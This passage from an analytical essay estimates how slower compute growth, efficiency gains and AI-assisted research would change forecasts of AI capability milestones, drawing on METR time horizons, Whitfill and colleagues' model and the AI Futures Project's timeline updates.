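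AI may also be speeding up the wrong parts of research for finding a new paradigm. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a participant describes testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. If half of research time goes to work other than coding, and faster coding can't replace any of it, even instant coding would only double output. Companies also have commercial reasons to use their agents on improvements they can ship soon.

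Many such improvements could make a new paradigm unnecessary for some time. Thirteen changes that each make compute go 1.2 times as far would together make it go more than ten times as far. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports gains that compounded in this way. The company, which has far fewer chips than the leading laboratories, matched the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the compute. Its run used roughly half as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining and cost about $0.5 million. But Magic then scaled up tenfold to get clearly beyond the open models.

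At Patel and Han's rate of improvement from better data and models, 1.9× a year, cutting the compute needed for a given capability tenfold would take 3.6 years. Cotra infers that if AI doubled the overall pace of progress, these gains would arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which would shorten that time to 14 to 17 months. The compute used in training runs has grown tenfold about every 17 months since 2020. Ordinary refinements could then replace that growth, even if each capability step still needed ten times more effective compute. But they would have to keep coming that fast as the easy ones ran out, and they would have to work in larger runs than the small experiments behind the 1.9× figure.

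## How forecasts change if no new paradigm arrives

Forecasters can turn a compute multiple into dates only by assuming how fast compute will grow. If training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a tenfold increase takes

years per tenfold increase = 1 / log₁₀(g)

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has in recent years, a tenfold increase will take 1.4 years. It would take 3.3 years at twofold annual growth and 5.7 years at 1.5-fold growth, which is roughly the rate that cheaper hardware alone would provide if spending stopped rising.

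Better methods and data shorten the time between capability steps. If they triple the effectiveness of each operation every year, effective compute grows 3*g*-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes about 0.85, 1.3 or 1.5 years, depending on *g*. Even a severe slowdown in compute growth would then add less than a year to each step.

These shorter times are optimistic because they assume that efficiency keeps tripling after compute growth collapses. Some methods help only in larger runs, and researchers need chips to find out which methods work. The opposite assumption is that efficiency gains slow in proportion to compute growth. If efficiency triples when compute grows fivefold, it grows as the 0.68th power of compute (ln 3 / ln 5), which gives the last column below.

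| Growth in training compute per year | Years per tenfold step, no efficiency gains | Threefold gains continue | Gains slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2× | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.5× | 5.7 | 1.5 | 3.4 |

A forecaster who expects spending to level off would forecast either 1.5 or 3.4 years per capability step, depending on whether efficiency gains need growing compute.

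### A model in which efficiency follows compute

Whitfill and colleagues, who measured how task length varies with compute within model families, also built a forecasting model in which progress slows in proportion to compute. In the model, METR's time horizon depends on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *A* is the quality of methods and *C* is training compute. Methods improve through experiments, which use compute *E*, and ideas get harder to find as methods get better:

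yearly growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

The constant λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If a company keeps *E* fixed, its progress slows because *A* in the denominator keeps rising. Progress holds steady only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so in the long run *A* grows at λ/β times the rate of *E*. If compute for both training and experiments grows at half its old rate (say, 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold), methods improve half as fast, and the time horizon grows half as fast.

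This last step works only if the time horizon rises as a fixed power of effective compute. The Llama and Qwen measurements roughly support that over about four orders of magnitude, apart from the flattening among the largest models.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information. In those projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. They assumed that compute would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029 to 2030 rate, and that hardware would keep getting cheaper as fast as it did from 2018 to 2025. On that path, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

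Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen in the slow period. If progress falls to a third of its old rate at the end of 2028, a milestone that was one year away takes three years, a delay of two, and one that was three years away takes nine, a delay of six. Diminishing returns to compute would lengthen these delays. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening in their data, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

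In its original time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR was less pessimistic. It expected limits on compute to slow the trend "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms to partly compensate.

The main model leaves out researchers' labor. In a rough check, Whitfill and colleagues added OpenAI's staff, which had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and found that halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This small difference reflects only human labor. If help from AI made research labor grow tenfold a year, the same formula with fivefold compute growth would give a slowdown of about 30%. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research keep accelerating progress without more chips.

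### Models that include AI's help with research

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, does model that feedback. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts when an Automated Coder will arrive, an AI that could replace all the coding staff of a leading AI company. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute such a system needs. It simulates the growth of effective compute from training compute, compute for experiments, human researchers and AI labor. In the simulation, growth in compute and human labor slows over time, while AI labor contributes more as the systems improve.

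With co-author Eli Lifland's settings, the group's median forecast for full coding automation was about five years later than in its previous model. The group attributed about one year of the difference to slower growth in compute and staff, about one to counting compute for experiments as an input, about two to weaker help from early AI systems, and the rest to other changes.

Slower growth therefore delayed this milestone much less than it delayed the one-month horizon in Whitfill's forecast. One reason is that in the AI Futures Model, each doubling of the time horizon can take less effective compute than the last. When every doubling was assumed to take the same amount, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. Under that same assumption, a doubling time of about four months, which fits the period since large-scale reinforcement learning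 (RL) began, brought the date back to 2030. These assumptions about doublings affected the date more than the assumed slowdown in compute and staff did.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when the milestone will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The simplest version of the speed-up method, with Kokotajlo's estimates, starts from a twofold speed-up. The part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every five months, and automation arrives at a 20-fold speed-up. That part must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The calculation does not include compute, so a compute slowdown would not affect the forecast until the trend in programmers' speed had already changed.

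The full model includes compute and links it to capability in much the same way as the forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* treats the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. The update also added a simulation of training, in which a better method improves an AI model only after the company has used compute to train with it. This makes very fast progress less likely, but the median dates for the Automated Coder were still November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Progress can be rapid even if each capability step always needs ten times more effective compute, provided better methods supply much of the increase.

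In November, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed changed these forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and other simple methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The full model gives February 2027 when limited to simulations that match the current speed-up.

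### The argument that 2030 is a fork

Another argument does not depend on simulation. AI progress has come from rapid growth in compute and in the number of researchers. Neither can grow at recent rates much beyond 2030, because chips, power, money and trained researchers will run short. So either AI systems become good enough by about then to accelerate research, or progress slows markedly.

The argument is sound about the inputs, but it is easy to construct outcomes between an explosion and a slowdown. At fivefold compute growth and threefold efficiency gains, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If compute growth fell to 1.5-fold, methods would have to become ten times as efficient each year to maintain that pace. That is 2.1 times (ln 10 / ln 3) the old rate of efficiency progress, somewhat less than the 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra inferred from the speed-up at Anthropic. AI could therefore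 help just enough to offset the chip slowdown, and progress would continue at roughly its old pace.

AI systems that begin to automate research in 2027 would do so while compute was still growing fast. If the same systems arrived in 2033, they would start with far more chips, but the supply would be growing slowly.

### Which results depend on a new paradigm

None of these models has a variable for new paradigms. Whitfill's forecast includes them indirectly, because it extends a trend from 2019 to 2025, when developers corrected the balance between model size and data and then learned to train reasoning models. The forecast thus assumes that developers will keep making discoveries of similar value, but more slowly as compute growth slows. Progress could be slower than forecast if nothing comparable to reasoning models follows, or faster if a new method made the time horizon respond more strongly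 to compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate past efficiency gains, including post-training, at 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×, so the data are consistent with very different rates of future progress.

In the AI Futures forecasts, AI research can be automated before a new paradigm arrives. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that the two most plausible gaps in current systems were learning on the job and learning from little data. But he thought that much larger versions of current systems, trained on longer and more varied RL tasks, might automate most AI research without closing either gap. Paradigm shifts would then start soon after research sped up. The group's 2027 dates therefore don't depend on anyone finding a new paradigm by then, but they would be wrong if AI research turned out to need abilities that current methods cannot produce.

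The forecasts' uncertainty shows in their late tails. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive by October 2070. Lifland had moved his forecasts later mainly to account for unknown errors in the model, and to a lesser extent for data shortages. Whether the lack of a new paradigm would delay automation matters most if progress is slow, because if progress is fast, automation arrives before most of the limits on compute take effect.

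In the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to this later step, arguing that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. People who expect slower progress often argue that AI must collect data in other fields, and that faster AI research will not remove this bottleneck. Collecting the data could be just as slow with a new paradigm, unless that paradigm needed much less of it.

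### Growth slows and no new paradigm arrives

The table below shows the results in ECI points a year, assuming that effective compute now grows 15-fold a year and that this growth produces the 15 points a year used in the August update. A tenfold increase in effective compute is then worth about 13 points, slightly more than the 9 to 11 estimated from pretraining alone.

| | Compute grows 2.5× a year | Compute grows 1.5× a year |
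|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gains slow with compute | 8.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Threefold efficiency gains continue | 11 points | 8.3 points |

In the slowest case, developers gain about 4 points a year, less than the 6 points a year that models without reasoning gained. Each tenfold step in effective compute then takes 3.4 years. The price of existing abilities would keep falling for a while as developers caught up with the best models, but milestones that need several more steps would move from the early 2030s into the 2040s. For example, four steps would take 13.5 years, compared with 3.4 years at today's pace.

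The first signs would appear in construction and finance. Companies would cancel or postpone sites planned for 2029 and later, and the record for the largest data center would stop rising. The size of training runs would level off next. The slowdown would show up in benchmark scores last, because companies would still be training on sites they had ordered before it began.

Growth in training compute could also slow before growth in total compute does. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer without enough chips to serve its customers may take some from research, even while its data centers are growing.

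### Efficiency keeps improving without a new paradigm

If efficiency kept tripling each year while compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the best models would gain about 8 points a year, a little over half of today's pace. If AI's help made efficiency improve 2.5 times as fast, they would gain about 17 points a year, slightly above today's pace, even with flat spending.

Both figures assume that the gains apply to the best model of the time, not just to models catching up with it.

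In this case, new models would repeatedly set records without larger training runs. One such model could be a delayed result of earlier research, as some think GPT-5.5 was. Several in a row, from companies that disclosed their compute, would show that efficiency no longer depended on growing runs. Gains from better methods at a fixed amount of compute would also hold steady instead of shrinking as the chip supply leveled off. Outsiders can follow those gains in public contests with small models, but only developers can measure them at the frontier.

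A developer in this position would have less reason to buy a cluster ten times larger, because waiting a year or two for better methods would achieve the same result. Competition would still give it a reason to buy, since a company that combined the larger cluster with the better methods would be one capability step ahead of a company that waited.

### A new paradigm arrives late

If a new paradigm arrives in the 2030s, far more computing capacity will be available than exists now. A method that makes the scaling curve steeper therefore adds more capability the later it arrives, while one that cuts the compute needed tenfold at every scale adds one capability step whenever it arrives.

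In the toy formula, suppose a new method performs as well as the old one at 10^26 operations but gains twice as many points from each tenfold increase in compute. Switching to it adds one capability step if the largest affordable run is 10^27 operations when the method is found, and three steps if the largest run is 10^29. At 10 points a step, three steps are 30 ECI points, which is two years of progress at today's pace or about eight years at the slow pace of 3.8 points a year.

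After the jump, progress would again depend on how fast compute grew. If compute grew 1.5-fold a year with no other efficiency gains, the new paradigm would cut the time needed to gain the same number of points from 5.7 years to 2.8, but would not by itself restore the pace of the 2020s.

Kokotajlo gives another reason to expect a late transition to be abrupt. The first methods to reach an important threshold will probably use compute inefficiently, so developers could improve them quickly. Developers would also have a large stock of chips to run copies of the new system. In December 2025 he said part of him expected extremely fast progress if the transition came late, though the group's model links late arrival with slower progress.

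A company with a promising method could also buy capacity from others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A small group could start even sooner, since Epoch AI finds that there has been almost no wait to rent less than $30 million worth of chips.

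Testing and training would still take time, and a new method might not suit chips built for Transformers. The earliest sign would be a new method whose advantage over the old one kept growing as tests got larger. Those tests might be private, in which case outsiders could see only a sudden jump in capability, without the new data centers that preceded earlier jumps.

### The forecasts against the record of 2026

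AI capabilities in 2026 have mostly exceeded forecasts. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, partly because he expected growth in RL to slow. His median forecast for the Automated Coder was then about 2030. By April 2026 it was mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's median moved from mid-2032 to January 2030 between December and August. Forecasts that move by years within months are useful for showing the direction of the evidence, but their exact dates deserve little confidence.

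However, the same group's 2025 scenario had been too optimistic. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them.

The change is easiest to see in METR's time horizons. METR's original paper illustrated the old trend by starting from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and doubling it every 218 days, which gives 2.5 hours for early 2026, about 14 months after o1's release. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its wide interval, 5.3 hours, is twice the prediction. In mid-January, Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15. Opus 4.6 reached about half her median within weeks.

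A one-month horizon of 167 working hours is 3.8 doublings from a 12-hour horizon. Models would reach it around the middle of 2027 at one doubling every four months, or in 2028 at the older pace of about seven months. Both dates come before most of the slowdown in OpenAI's projection, so Whitfill's date of 2033 for this milestone now looks much too late. The proportional slowdown could still apply to milestones that models have not reached when compute growth falls.

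Those include reliable work on long tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed half the time on some software tasks that are easy to check, need few new ideas, and would take a person years or even decades. It expected 90% success only on tasks that would take a person hours or days. By Whitfill's reasoning, a compute slowdown would delay 90% reliability much more than 50% reliability.

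The largest sites and spending on them both kept growing in 2026, so we can't use that year to judge how efficiency changes when compute growth slows.

It is also unclear what caused this year's acceleration. METR mostly credits AI's help, but Tadepalli thinks experimental compute is a likely driver. METR's rejection of training compute as the cause does not rule this out. On Cotra's figures, methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Whitfill's equation implies that this would take roughly 2.5 to 3 times the trend level of experimental compute if λ is 1, or 6 to 9 times if λ is 0.5.

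A company whose compute is growing quickly could make increases of that size, but in the equation the benefit of a single increase fades as ideas get harder to find. The benefit of help from AI could last longer, because better models supply more research labor. Anthropic could help distinguish between the two explanations by publishing how much compute it used for experiments each month. If that compute returned to its old trend and the faster progress continued, Tadepalli's explanation would become much less likely.
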